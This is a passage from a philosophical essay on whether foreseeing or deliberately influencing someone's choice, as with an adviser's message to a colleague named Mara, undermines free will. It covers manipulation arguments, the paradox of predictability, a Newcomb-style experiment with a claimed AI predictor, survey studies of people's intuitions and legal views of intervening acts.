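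Foresight also seems unnecessary. De Marco and Cyr describe a novice surgeon who attempts the same operation on a woman called Nelida and succeeds by luck. Most of his later patients die, and one survivor becomes obsessed with petting penguins. He could not have predicted what Nelida would do, but she seems as blameless as Sally. In another case, a coffee cup falls onto the button of a machine in a truck, and the machine rewrites the values of a stranger asleep on a passing bus, a change that nobody foresaw or intended.

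In all of these cases, something changed the victim's values by bypassing her own judgement. Philosophers who hold bypassing views think this removes her responsibility. They can say the same about someone whose values change in an electrical storm, a case that is hard to explain on manipulator-focused views. But Manny had no earlier values for Diana to bypass, so bypassing can't explain what is wrong in his case. De Marco and Cyr conclude that every existing view has some counterintuitive implication.

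Waller's condition also covers influences that hardly anybody objects to. Suppose Carl has been cranky lately and eats a Snickers bar because a friend suggests it. The friend intended this and brought it about, so Waller has to say Carl is less to blame for eating it than he would otherwise have been. Waller can reply that the difference may be tiny, but then her condition doesn't explain why Manny's responsibility should be reduced so much more than Carl's.

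### The hard-line reply

Some compatibilists stop looking for a difference between Manny and Danny and hold that both are free. Michael McKenna calls this the hard-line reply, and Russell's hard compatibilists give the same kind of answer. McKenna prefers it because he expects that an incompatibilist can rewrite the story to remove any difference a compatibilist proposes. Those who give this reply must accept that a man can steal freely even if a goddess built him to commit that theft.

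Some versions are less sweeping. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks that someone can be responsible if others determined his acts only by designing him at the start of his life, but not if they manipulate him directly at the time. Under direct manipulation, the process that produces the act isn't his own in the way Fischer's theory requires. Garnett thinks that people like Manny may be fair targets for praise and blame, but that they lack a valuable kind of freedom because they are subject to someone else's will.

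This dispute matters much less for Mara's freedom than for Manny's. If he is free, the adviser's one message can hardly have made her unfree. If he isn't, that may be because Diana chose everything he started with, and the adviser did nothing like that to Mara. So you can reject the hard line about Manny and still think Mara chose freely.

### An honest friend

Suppose you are about to sign the lease on a flat. A friend who has known you for twenty years knows that neither the high rent nor warnings about the area will put you off, but that you sleep badly. So she tells you, truthfully, that the nightclub downstairs stays open until four. She is 99% sure that you won't sign once you hear this, and you don't. Without her remark, the chance that you would refuse was only 2%, so the remark had an effect of 0.97, the same as the adviser's message had on the reluctant Mara.

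Your friend foresaw and intended your refusal, and she brought it about by choosing a true argument that would persuade you. Few people would say that you refused unfreely. If she also had a dozen other arguments ready in case the first one failed, she might even count as the source of your refusal under Deery and Nahmias's test, although all she did was tell you something you had good reason to care about.

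Your friend told the truth, and so did the adviser who told Mara that bailiffs were at the merchant's door and he had four minutes to find the money, so they don't differ in honesty about the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among manipulative tactics inducing an emotional state that makes an act seem more appropriate than it is. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a more general account, Robert Noggle's, as the most influential. On this account, manipulation is trickery in which the influencer tries to get someone to violate what the influencer regards as the norms for belief, desire or emotion. Your friend wants you to give the noise the weight she thinks it deserves, whereas an adviser who exploits panic wants Mara to give the four minutes far more weight than he thinks they deserve.

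This seems a good account of what he is doing wrong, but it depends on his beliefs. Suppose he sincerely believes that panic is the right response to bailiffs. He is no longer tricking her by his own standards, but she is just as panicked, and news of her colleague's pension would affect her decision just as little. To judge whether she was free, we should look at what the message did to her ability to weigh reasons. Your friend's remark left your ability to weigh reasons intact, since you would probably have signed if you had then learned that the nightclub was about to close for good.

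Your friend may also differ from a manipulator in how she would respond to a good reason against her view. If she learned that the nightclub was closing, she would tell you and stop objecting to the flat, because she wants you to live somewhere that suits you. An adviser who wants the invoice paid whatever the reasons against it would hide the news about the pension or look for something to outweigh it. Torek says that Diana "usurps" the man's control over the theft because she could have found other motives to make him steal if his deliberations had gone differently. A friend who lets your reasons change her mind doesn't usurp your control.

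Garnett explains the difference by asking whether the target would object. He calls the freedom that manipulation threatens social autonomy, meaning independence from other people's wills. An influencer doesn't subject you to his will if you are able to understand what he intends to get you to do and how, and you wouldn't reject that intention if you knew of it. Most people want to act on good reasons, so they welcome rational persuasion. They can also welcome other kinds of influence, as a smoker does when she hires a hypnotist to help her quit. But a religious believer who cares more about keeping her faith than about evidence might reject any attempt to argue her out of it. If someone forced her to listen to good arguments against her religion and she lost her faith, Garnett would say that this person had subjected her to their will.

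If you would reject the influencer's intention, the extent of your subjection depends on three things.

1. How strongly you would reject it.
2. How much his influence raises the probability that you do what he intends.
3. How specific his intention is. Someone who gets you to stay in your room subjects you to his will more than someone who gets you to stay in the country.

The second of these is the effect of the message, and it is the only one that the figures for Mara measure. The willing Mara would barely be subject to the adviser's will, even if she hated the idea that he was trying to influence her, because his message had an effect of only 0.02. The reluctant Mara might be highly subject to it, since he wanted one particular invoice approved and the effect was 0.97. But if she would say that she was glad to hear about the merchant's staff and didn't mind why the adviser told her, she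 wouldn't be subject to his will at all.

One difficulty is that an influencer might also have shaped what the target objects to. The residents of Walden Two wouldn't reject the planners' intentions, because the planners taught them not to. Garnett therefore adds that someone's lack of objection doesn't count if it results from subjection to another's will. With that addition, his account plausibly explains what the use of a forecast can take away, which is independence from others. But Garnett doesn't think that moral responsibility requires this independence. Mara could have been very much subject to the adviser's will and still deserve blame for approving the invoice.

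### Fallbacks that nobody uses

The two advisers send Mara the same email, and in both cases she reads it, thinks the same thoughts and approves the invoice. The only difference is that one adviser has ten more messages in his drafts folder. Deery and Nahmias's account suggests that these drafts could make her less free, because they make his link to the approval more stable. They can set aside Frankfurt's Black because he did nothing and so didn't cause Jones's decision, but they can't set aside this adviser for the same reason, since he helped cause Mara's approval. Yet the unsent emails seem irrelevant to how much control she had over this decision.

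The political philosopher Philip Pettit defends an idea of freedom on which they might matter. He argues that you are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in your choices at will, even if that person never does. The standard example is a slave whose kind master always lets him do as he likes. The slave lives without interference, but only because his master permits it.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the rival view that freedom is the absence of interference, explain the slave's unfreedom by how likely the master is to interfere. Goldwater reports that they accept that this makes unfreedom a matter of probability. Pettit objects that the slave could then become freer by flattering his master into a better mood, even though he would still be just as much at the master's mercy. Goldwater also disagrees with Pettit, but for a different reason: he argues that the supposed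 cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference.

The probability in this dispute is the chance that the influencer will interfere, whereas the adviser's 99% is about what Mara will do *if* he writes. On Pettit's view, she could be unfree even if he was almost certain never to write again, provided he could get his way whenever he chose and nothing held him back. A colleague who can predict her equally well, but whose emails she never opens, has no such power over her. Lipton is right that merely knowing what someone will do doesn't make that person less free, but Pettit would add that being able to use the knowledge unchecked can make them less free before anyone uses it.

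The honest friend is a harder case for Pettit. He doesn't count giving someone good reasons as interference, so her power to persuade you that way doesn't threaten your freedom. But anyone who knows you that well probably also knows how to frighten you. If that ability alone made you unfree, you would be unfree with everyone close to you. Pettit can answer that such a power makes you unfree only if nothing checks it. You can stop taking your friend's calls, and she knows it. Mara may not be able to ignore the firm's accountant. If the firm barred him from contacting her about payments, she would be freer in Pettit's sense, even if he could still predict exactly how she would respond.

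## When people learn that they have been predicted

Mara doesn't know about the adviser's forecast. Suppose he tells her in his message that he is 99% sure she will approve the invoice. She could now refuse just to prove him wrong, and this power to defy him may seem to be what makes her free. Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, which presents ideas from Véliz's book, advises people who hear a forecast to ask who benefits if they believe it, and then to choose whether to comply with it or defy it.

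The added line also changes what the adviser has to forecast. He was 99% sure how Mara would respond to a message that didn't mention his confidence. If she refuses after reading the longer message, that doesn't show he was wrong, because his forecast was about a message he never sent. He would need a new forecast of what she will do after hearing that forecast, and sometimes no forecast he could announce would come true.

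### The paradox of predictability

Suppose Mara has resolved to do the opposite of whatever the adviser says she will do. If he says she will approve, she will refuse, and vice versa, so he can't announce a correct forecast, however well he knows her. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. It seems paradoxical because if determinism is true, there is already a correct answer, yet he can't give it.

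Michael Scriven, who made the puzzle well known in 1965, thought it revealed an essential unpredictability in human behaviour. But a simple machine raises the same puzzle. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If you give it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. The box is fully deterministic, and anyone who can write a short computer program can build one.

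Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers explain the paradox by distinguishing a predictor outside the universe from one inside it. Suppose the adviser sees that Mara will do the opposite of whatever he forecasts, and announces that she will approve. An outside observer who knew all the facts could work out that he will say this and that she will then refuse. The adviser can work this out too, and could write "she will refuse" and seal it in an envelope. But if he told her, she would approve, because her choice depends partly on what he announces. Under determinism, the past fixes both his announcement and her choice, but the two need not match.

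Ismael adds that determinism doesn't guarantee that a perfect predictor could exist inside the universe. The light-cone limit is one obstacle. Even if influences could travel at any speed, a past event you had missed could still change the outcome, however many others you knew about. To be certain, you would also have to know that your list of events was complete, and you can't learn that by adding more events to it.

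Even a predictor with no such gaps would fail against the box, because its forecast helps determine which light flashes. Ismael calls this an interference effect. Such effects are negligible in forecasting the tides but common in social life. Election forecasts affect who turns out to vote, and investors trade on one another's predictions.

### Whether defiance shows freedom

Ismael cautiously suggests that we may be free in the sense that we can both prove any announced forecast wrong and decide without first having to find out what we will decide. The ability to prove forecasts wrong isn't enough by itself, because the box has it too and nobody thinks the box is free.

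It can even make a person easier to control. Compare three versions of Mara, each of whom hears one of two forecasts.

| | Adviser says she will approve | Adviser says she will refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary Mara | Refuses | Approves |
| Compliant Mara | Approves | Refuses |
| Mara who considers only the invoice | Refuses | Refuses |

The contrary Mara proves every announcement wrong, but the adviser can get her approval by saying that he expects her to refuse. He can still privately predict her response perfectly. He has just as much control over the compliant Mara, who does whatever he says she will do. But he can't control the third Mara with his announcements, because they make no difference to her. If he correctly tells her that she will refuse, she still refuses for her own reasons.

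Rummens and Cuypers agree that unpredictability is neither necessary nor sufficient for freedom. They conjecture that free agents need what they call take-it-or-leave-it control, the ability to consider other facts before deciding whether to go along with an announced forecast. Someone with this control might reject a forecast on learning that the forecaster is using it to manipulate her, or that it relies on an effect of her upbringing that she would rather not give in to. A deterministic mechanism could do this too, but a person with such control is responding to reasons, and the forecast has given her a new fact to consider.

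### What disclosure can reveal

Telling Mara about the forecast can also show whether the adviser's influence works only while he hides it. Suppose he admits that he mentioned the merchant's staff because he expected this to get her approval. If the probability that she approves then falls from 0.99 to 0.20, his influence seems to have depended on her not knowing why he mentioned them. If the probability falls only to 0.98, his influence didn't depend on that. The friend who warned you about the nightclub could admit that she expected the warning to put you off the flat, and it would still work, because you would still need to sleep.

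The result can mislead in both directions, though. Mara might refuse only because she resents the adviser for studying her, and might reject a good argument for the same reason. He could check this by making the same admission about an argument she would normally accept. Some bad influences also still work after they are disclosed. If the adviser writes that bailiffs are at the merchant's door, and adds that he is counting on her to panic, she may panic anyway. Finding out whether she could weigh reasons in that state would still require the pension news.

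### Why you can't look up your own decision

Even if Mara trusts the forecast and has no wish to defy it, she can't skip the thinking and simply note that she is going to approve. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, explains that *whether I will* do something and *whether to* do it are different questions, and different considerations bear on them. You predict that you will lose a match from evidence, such as how good your opponent is, but you decide to lose it because of what you think counts in favour of losing.

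Hieronymi imagines that neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go. But if they want you to walk intentionally, they still have to get you to decide to walk, because your prediction won't make you decide. Similarly, Mara can learn from the adviser's 99% figure what she will probably do, but not whether the firm should pay for timber that never arrived. Ismael points out that waiting to see what you will decide generally doesn't work either, because you may never decide if you only wait.

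Some philosophers, following Kant, conclude that deciding and predicting belong to separate standpoints, so you can't be certain what you will do while you are still deciding. Hieronymi rejects this. Suppose your best friend is sure that you will adopt a certain child. You trust her judgement and say "Yes, I know I will", but the decision is momentous and you haven't made it yet. As you slowly come to see the reasons for adopting, you don't have to forget what she said. If anything, you become more confident that she knows you well.

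Hieronymi thinks the opposing view confuses being certain of an outcome with thinking that your decision makes no difference to it. Mill made a similar complaint about the word "necessity". You may have no control over whether you develop a genetic illness, even if your chance of getting it is 30%. The adoption, by contrast, is certain, but it will happen only because you decide on it.

Ismael treats a decision as a kind of self-fulfilling prediction, one that helps to make itself true. You can't be wrong about what you have decided. On this view, you can't have settled beliefs about your own future until you have chosen. That is hard to reconcile with being certain beforehand about the adoption in Hieronymi's example. The example is convincing, but it doesn't undermine Ismael's main point, because your certainty still depends on a decision you have to make.

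A forecast can still help someone who is deciding. If Mara learns that she will probably give in, she can pass the invoice to a colleague before she reads any more about the merchant. But she could also use the forecast as an excuse. Hieronymi discusses Stephen White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. He expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he reveals it now, when it will make him popular. In another version, he reveals it now because he would otherwise let it slip later, when it would do far more harm. Both act on a prediction about themselves, but only the first Pierre uses it to get something he knows he should give up. Mara would be like the first Pierre if she reasoned that she was bound to approve and might as well enjoy her friend's gratitude today.

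### Newcomb's problem with an AI as the predictor

People can also learn that someone has predicted their choice without learning what the prediction was. This happens in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the usual version, a predictor with an excellent record offers you a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. Your choice cannot change what is in the closed box, because the predictor has already acted on its prediction. It put $1 million inside if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

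One argument for taking both boxes is that you will end up with $1,000 more, whatever the closed box contains. Philosophers call this causal reasoning. Evidential reasoning supports taking only the closed box. People who do so nearly always find the million, so making that choice would be strong evidence that the money is there.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four preregistered studies with 1,305 participants, most of whom faced a small version of this problem for real money. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told some participants that an AI had predicted their choice and put the $3 in Box B only if it predicted that they would take Box B alone.

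The experiments show what people do when they think a machine has predicted them. They are not evidence that a machine can predict people, because no AI was predicting anyone. In the first study, for example, the supposed AI always "predicted" that people would take only Box B.

In the first study, the comparison group learned that a random picker wheel had determined what was in Box B. In the second study, some participants first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot, which asked about an expensive purchase and their attitude to luck, described their personality, and claimed to know what they would do next. Others only read that an AI had predicted their choice. The two groups gave up the sure dollar about equally often, and the difference was not significant.

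The third study used imaginary situations with no money at stake. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you would interview elsewhere, and you choose whether to accept an interview with another company. As with the boxes, turning down the interview can't change the company's decision. Some participants read that an AI had made the prediction, and others that an experienced manager had.

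| Share who gave up the sure benefit | No predictor | AI | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, boxes | 26.0% | 41.0% | – |
| Study 2, boxes, no interaction | 15.3% | 45.0% | – |
| Study 2, boxes, after interaction | 15.3% | 42.0% | – |
| Study 3, imaginary situations | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

Across the first two studies, telling people that an AI had predicted their choice multiplied their odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so this does not mean that people were 3.39 times as likely to give it up.) The odds roughly doubled in the first study and rose to about four times as high in the second. In the third study, telling people that human experts had predicted their choice had a somewhat larger effect, which suggests that the effect does not depend on the predictor being an AI.

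Naito and Shirado think that believing in the AI moved people towards evidential reasoning. In their version, if *p* is the probability that the prediction matches your choice, you can expect 3*p* dollars from taking only Box B and 1 + 3(1 − *p*) from taking both. Evidential reasoning therefore favours taking one box only if *p* is above two-thirds. But participants in the second study thought on average that the AI would be right about 62% of the time, which is too low. And those who took one box didn't rate the AI's accuracy significantly higher than those who took both did.

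The researchers infer that people who took one box more often treated their choice as revealing what they were going to do all along. This is possible, but the researchers estimated that tendency only from the choices themselves. Some participants' comments suggest a different explanation. Several people who took only Box B wrote that they had expected the AI to predict the cautious choice, so they did the opposite. If it had predicted what they expected, Box B would have been empty and they would have left with nothing. Like Ismael's box, they acted to make a prediction false, but they didn't know what the prediction was and would lose money if they succeeded.

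In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. For about half of them, the supposed AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the rest it always predicted that they would take both boxes. People in the second group took Box B alone less and less often. In the last round, 30.6% did, twice the 15.3% in the second study's random condition, where people played only once. Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, although its predictions never changed.

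Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, but people may have been responding to the money rather than deferring to the AI. When the AI always predicted two boxes, Box B was always empty, so people who took only that box earned nothing and had a reason to switch to taking both. When the AI always predicted one box, people didn't shift towards taking one box. The predictions came true more often because they determined the payoffs, much as companies in Véliz's example make a prediction that an applicant is unemployable come true by refusing to hire them.

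The willing Mara showed that a forecast can be accurate when the message has almost no effect. In the second study, by contrast, the claim that an AI had predicted people's choices raised the share who gave up the dollar by almost 30 percentage points, though no real forecast had been made. An adviser who knew nothing about Mara might therefore influence her just by saying that he already knew what she would do. If so, disclosing a forecast isn't a neutral test of whether someone is free, because it can change the choice.

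### Living without a script

A forecast might leave people responsible for what they do and still take away another kind of freedom. Gingerich (2022), in *Spontaneous Freedom*, describes the freedom we associate with free spirits and the open road. He argues that people are free in this sense when their actions feel unplanned, optional and their own, and actually are. His main example is Peter Walsh in Virginia Woolf's *Mrs. Dalloway*. Peter has just arrived in London, and almost nobody knows he is there. He stands in Trafalgar Square and feels that he could wander down any of "endless avenues".

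Peter could therefore be wrong about being free. If an evil genius had secretly scripted his walk, he would feel the same delight, but the walk would not be spontaneous. Gingerich says the same would be true if neuroscientists had programmed Peter as a baby to take this exact route. But if nothing except his upbringing or the laws of nature determined the route, he could still be spontaneously free, because nobody would have planned it.

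Suppose Peter's old friend Clarissa Dalloway knows him so well that she privately writes down every street he will take. He isn't following her list, so his walk is still unplanned. In a footnote, Gingerich leaves open whether such a detailed prediction would make the walk less original. His objection to the neuroscientists suggests that it would. He says that Peter's walk adds nothing new to our understanding of how people might live if the neuroscientists have already worked it out, and Clarissa has worked it out too. But the walk seems to lose novelty rather than freedom. If two composers independently write the same tune, the second composes it as freely as the first, even though the tune is no longer new.

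Showing Peter the list before he set off would threaten his spontaneous freedom more than Clarissa's private knowledge of the forecast does. Whether he followed the list or avoided the streets on it, it would be hard for him to feel that his afternoon was open. Mara has little of this freedom to lose, whether or not she knows about the prediction. She has a duty to her firm and only two obvious options, and Gingerich thinks it may be nearly impossible to feel spontaneously free when choosing between two.

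However, private knowledge can threaten people's independence from one another. *Freedom and Unpredictability* (Garnett 2013) discusses Derek Parfit's story of a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational, and threats stop working on him. Garnett points out that the man's unpredictability protects him. With a manual listing the drugged man's responses, the robber could look up how to make him open the safe.

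Garnett agrees with Pettit that an unused power over you can make you less free, and holds that someone who can predict you in most situations has such a power even if you never find out. A single forecast about an invoice matters much less, since Garnett requires only that people be somewhat unpredictable overall, not in everything they do. Defying forecasts doesn't necessarily protect your freedom. The contrary Mara proves the adviser wrong every time he announces a forecast, but he knows exactly how she will respond, so he can control her as easily as a robber with the manual could control the drugged man.

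## How ordinary people and courts judge foreseen choices

Philosophers on both sides of the free-will debate say that common sense agrees with them. Kane has written that most people start out as "natural incompatibilists", while Wolf has claimed that her compatibilist view fits all our intuitions about responsibility. To test these claims in *Surveying Freedom*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) described a perfectly predicted choice to students who had not yet studied free will. The team included two compatibilists and two incompatibilists.

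Their story replaces Laplace's intellect with a supercomputer in the next century that can deduce the future from all the laws of nature and the current state of everything in the world. In 2150, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob Fidelity Bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does. The students had to assume that Jeremy never hears about the prediction, and then say whether he robs the bank of his own free will.

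Sixteen of the 21 students (76%) said that Jeremy acts freely when he commits the robbery. In other versions of the story, 68% said that he acts freely when he saves a child from a burning building, and 79% said so when he goes jogging. Of the students who judged whether he is to blame for the robbery, 83% blamed him. No group had more than 22 students, so each percentage is a rough estimate, but most students in each of these groups judged that Jeremy acts freely or is to blame.

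The students were more divided over whether Jeremy could have chosen otherwise. Two-thirds thought he could have chosen not to rob the bank, but only 38% thought he could have chosen not to save the child. This looks like Wolf's asymmetry, the view that someone can deserve praise for a good act she could not have avoided. But the students asked whether Jeremy acted freely were not the ones asked whether he could have chosen otherwise, so we don't know how many would have said that he saved the child freely and also that he couldn't have chosen not to.

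*A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, by Nahmias and Thompson, presents a later story in which the predictions are based on the person's own brain activity. For a month, a woman called Jill wears a cap that records all her brain activity. Neuroscientists use the recordings to correctly predict every decision she makes before she is aware of making it. Like the contrary Mara, Jill sometimes tries to trick her predictors by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too. On election day they predict that she will vote for Green for governor, and she does. The neuroscientists cannot change what happens in her brain.

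Of 122 students who read about Jill, 91% agreed that she voted of her own free will and 90% that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12% agreed that people would have no free will if this technology existed. Most weren't dismissing it as fantasy, since 80% thought it could exist one day. The writer Sam Harris, by contrast, has used a similar device to argue that free will is an illusion.

In another version, which 166 people read, the neuroscientists can also alter Jill's brain without her noticing, and they do so to change one of her votes. About 80% said she lacked free will when this happened. Most people (74%) still called her vote free when the neuroscientists left it alone, compared with 91% when the neuroscientists had no power to interfere. Pettit might cite that drop as support, because it suggests that an unused power over Jill makes her seem less free to some people.

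Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, found the same contrast between prediction and manipulation in three experiments. The contrast remained when they emphasised that the mind is physical, and when they replaced the brain scanners with mindreaders, a scenario that suggests the mind is separate from the body. So people's answers don't seem to depend on whether they think the mind is physical.

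Nahmias and Thompson think these judgments depend on whether the person's reasons still make a difference. On their account, people hesitate to hold someone responsible when they think factors other than her reasons fully caused what she did. The scanner detects Jill's reasons without interfering with their effect on what she does. Only about a fifth of the 122 students thought her reasons had no effect on what she did, and students who thought the technology would make people's mental states irrelevant were also more likely to deny free will. List's friends can predict his restaurant order for much the same reason that the neuroscientists can predict Jill's vote.

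### Whether people believed the prediction

Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that people had been imagining imperfect prediction, in which case these answers would tell us little about perfect prediction. They gave each of 102 people one of the two stories about Jill. Of those who read that the neuroscientists only predicted her vote, 94% called it free, while everyone who read that the neuroscientists had manipulated it called it unfree. But most of those who called the predicted vote free also said that Jill could still have voted differently. The effect was weaker when Jill only had to press a button with her left or right hand.

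| Those who called the predicted act free and said that Jill could still have done otherwise | Vote | Button press |
|---|---|---|
| After the predictive brain activity occurred | 69% | 24% |
| When she became aware of what she was going to do | 81% | 51% |
| By changing her mind at that point | 84% | 62% |

Rose and colleagues call this intrusion. They think people naturally regard human choices as undetermined and therefore misread the story. They argue that if the brain activity predicts the vote with 100% accuracy, Jill can't vote differently once that activity has occurred. Vihvelin would object that this confuses what Jill never *will* do with what she *can't* do. A compatibilist could also take "could have voted differently" to mean that Jill would have done so if she had wanted to, which the story doesn't rule out.

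A further experiment makes that second reading difficult to accept. Rose and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that someone with exactly the same brain activity as Jill could still decide to use the other hand. Among those who read the prediction story, the average answer was 5.23 on a scale from 1 to 7, so many of them seem to have thought the choice was undetermined. They may still have accepted the forecast. Molina held that a person could do otherwise in exactly the circumstances in which God knows she won't, and the participants may have shared his idea that a choice can be both certain and open.

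Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, asked more directly whether people believed the forecast. Their 1,296 participants read either the story of the supercomputer or one about a universe that restarts repeatedly and always unfolds the same way. In some versions a robot took Jeremy's place. Two-thirds thought their story was impossible. They were then asked to suppose it was true and rate the chance, from 0 to 100, that events would turn out differently. Half of those who read about a particular human or robot chose a number above zero, although the stories implied that the chance was zero. Among people who read about a human and did choose zero, only 39% said that he acted freely.

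So the large majority in the original survey may have depended on people who didn't accept the whole story. But the slider doesn't identify those people reliably. Zero was labelled "very unlikely", not "impossible", so someone who chose 2 may still have accepted the story. The people who chose zero may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their views about freedom. And the 39% who apparently accepted the prediction and still called the act free are a sizeable minority.

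The objection matters less for Mara's case than for whether free will is compatible with determinism, because her adviser is only 99% sure. People who gave Jeremy a slight chance of acting against the supercomputer's prediction were imagining a case more like hers, and they were more willing to call him free than people who gave him no chance. But some participants probably imagined much weaker forecasts than the adviser's. In the last experiment by Rose and colleagues, the universe starts again just before Jill presses the button with her left hand, and the neuroscientists predict her choice again. On average, people thought there was a 33% chance that she would use her right hand this time.

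In *Do People Understand Determinism?*, Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer gave each of 556 people one of seven descriptions of determinism from earlier research, including the supercomputer story, and tested whether they could draw three correct inferences from it. Only 16 people (3%) got all three right, and 34% got none right. If people don't understand what the story implies, their verdict on Jeremy doesn't show whether they think determinism is compatible with free will.

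In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Knobe (2025) thinks that the strange answers reveal what people really believe. Many say that if everything had earlier causes, people's actions wouldn't depend on their beliefs and values, though they agree that a computer's output would still depend on its data and code. Knobe takes this to mean they think determinism would destroy human agency. Sam Murray replied in the comments that a fair number of participants agree both that a person will do something no matter what and that there is a slight chance he will choose not to. Murray suspects that people without philosophical training have no concept of determinism. Knobe thinks they have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do.

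Whichever of them is right, people can understand that someone has rewired Jill's brain without understanding determinism. Their judgement that rewiring her brain makes her unfree, and that reading it doesn't, is therefore more reliable than any conclusion about whether they are compatibilists.

### When the predictor brings about the act

In all these stories, the predictors either leave the person alone or change her brain directly. Nobody tells Jill something true that will affect her vote, so the stories don't show how people would judge Mara's response to an ordinary message. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) comes closest to testing this.

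The researchers ran seven experiments with 480 people each, using six stories with the same structure. In one, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper in Manhattan drops a nut, which lands in a cup of coffee. A businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and Cedric, sitting across from him, hits his head on the ground and dies. The researchers changed what the tourist knew and wanted one step at a time. At first, he is only getting rid of a bad nut. By the sixth experiment, he drops it because he wants Cedric dead and knows that the businessman would rather kill Cedric than be scalded. In the seventh, he can instead drop a pill containing a drug that makes the businessman want to kill.

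Participants rated both men from 1 to 7 on moral responsibility, free will, blame and causation, and the researchers averaged the four ratings. The table shows how the ratings differed with each change, across all six stories. The target intends the death in every row except the first, where he only foresees it.

| Change in the influencer | Rating of the target | Rating of the influencer |
|---|---|---|
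| Foresees what the target will do | 3.92 → 4.20 | 3.63 → 4.12 |
| Also intends the target to do it | 5.83 → 5.47 | 3.86 → 4.95 |
| Also intends the death | 5.44 → 4.87 | 5.13 → 6.11 |
| Bypasses the target's reasoning instead of changing his surroundings | 5.42 → 3.63 | 5.90 → 6.50 |

Foresight made people judge the influencer more responsible, but it didn't make them judge the target less responsible. The target's rating rose slightly, though the rise was not statistically significant. When the influencer also intended the act or the death, the target's rating fell a little. But the target's intentions lowered the influencer's rating by a similar amount, even though the target acted later and so couldn't have affected what the influencer did. People may therefore have been dividing responsibility between two men who wanted the same thing, rather than treating one of them as less free.

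Another reason not to rely much on the effect of intending the death is that it is about as large as the difference between two groups who read the same stories. The sixth and seventh experiments both included the version in which the influencer intends the death and brings it about by changing the target's surroundings. One group rated the target 4.87 and the other 5.42. Bypassing the target's reasoning had an effect roughly three times as large, and it was the only one of these changes that moved his rating from above the middle of the scale to below it.

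Like Mara's adviser, the tourist who drops the nut to kill Cedric knows how another person will respond, wants that response and changes the situation to produce it. In the seventh experiment, people influenced in this way scored 5.23 on free will alone, compared with 2.78 when the influencer bypassed their reasoning. This suggests that most people would say Mara approved the invoice freely, but it's only a rough guide because hot coffee threatens pain, which the adviser's message doesn't, and few people are as ready to kill as the businessman.

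A proper test would show people the adviser's message and vary three things separately: whether he can predict Mara's response, whether she would have approved without the message, and whether news of her colleague's pension would have changed her mind. The Naito and Shirado experiments were not such a test, because they measured how people chose when they believed in a prediction, not whether anyone considered those choices free.

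### What the surveys can settle

Nahmias and colleagues argue that philosophers who go against most people's judgements about free will have to explain why we should accept their view, though they don't claim that a survey could resolve the debate. If philosophers treat "free will" as a technical term and define it as they like, it might have little to do with how people actually praise and blame each other, which is what most of the philosophers wanted to understand.

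This is a good reason to care how people use the word "free", but the majority can still be wrong about a particular person. A survey of strangers can't show whether Mara was still able to weigh her colleague's pension after the news of the bailiffs, because that is a fact about her mind. The people surveyed so far have also been a narrow group, mostly American students and people who take online surveys for money.

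Surveys are more useful for checking an argument that relies on an intuition. Murray and Lombrozo apply their results to the manipulation argument for incompatibilism. Only manipulation that bypassed the target's reasoning led people to judge that a target who intended the death wasn't responsible. Determinism doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning, so it lacks the feature that produced the intuition. This doesn't answer Mele's story about Diana, which involves no bypassing.

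The surveys are more relevant to the argument that the adviser operated Mara like a switch. Most people who read about Jill didn't conclude that she was unfree because she was predictable, so someone defending the argument can't present that inference as common sense. They would have to rely instead on what the adviser did with his forecast.

### Foreseeable acts and voluntary acts

When someone else's act comes between a defendant's conduct and the harm, English law treats how foreseeable that act was and whether it was voluntary as separate questions. An act can be both foreseeable and voluntary, and the law doesn't treat its foreseeability as evidence that it was involuntary.

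H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of voluntary intervening acts in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken and starts a fire. If a breeze spreads the fire, he has caused the forest to burn down. But if the flames are about to go out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused the forest fire. On their account, a free, deliberate and informed act that is meant to bring about the harm breaks the causal connection between the first person's act and that harm.

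Hart and Honoré treated persuasion as a different relationship, in which one person gives another a reason to act. The law can also hold people liable for persuasion. In Lumley v Gye (1853), a theatre manager persuaded the singer Johanna Wagner to break her contract with a rival. The court held that the rival could sue him, even though he had not forced her.

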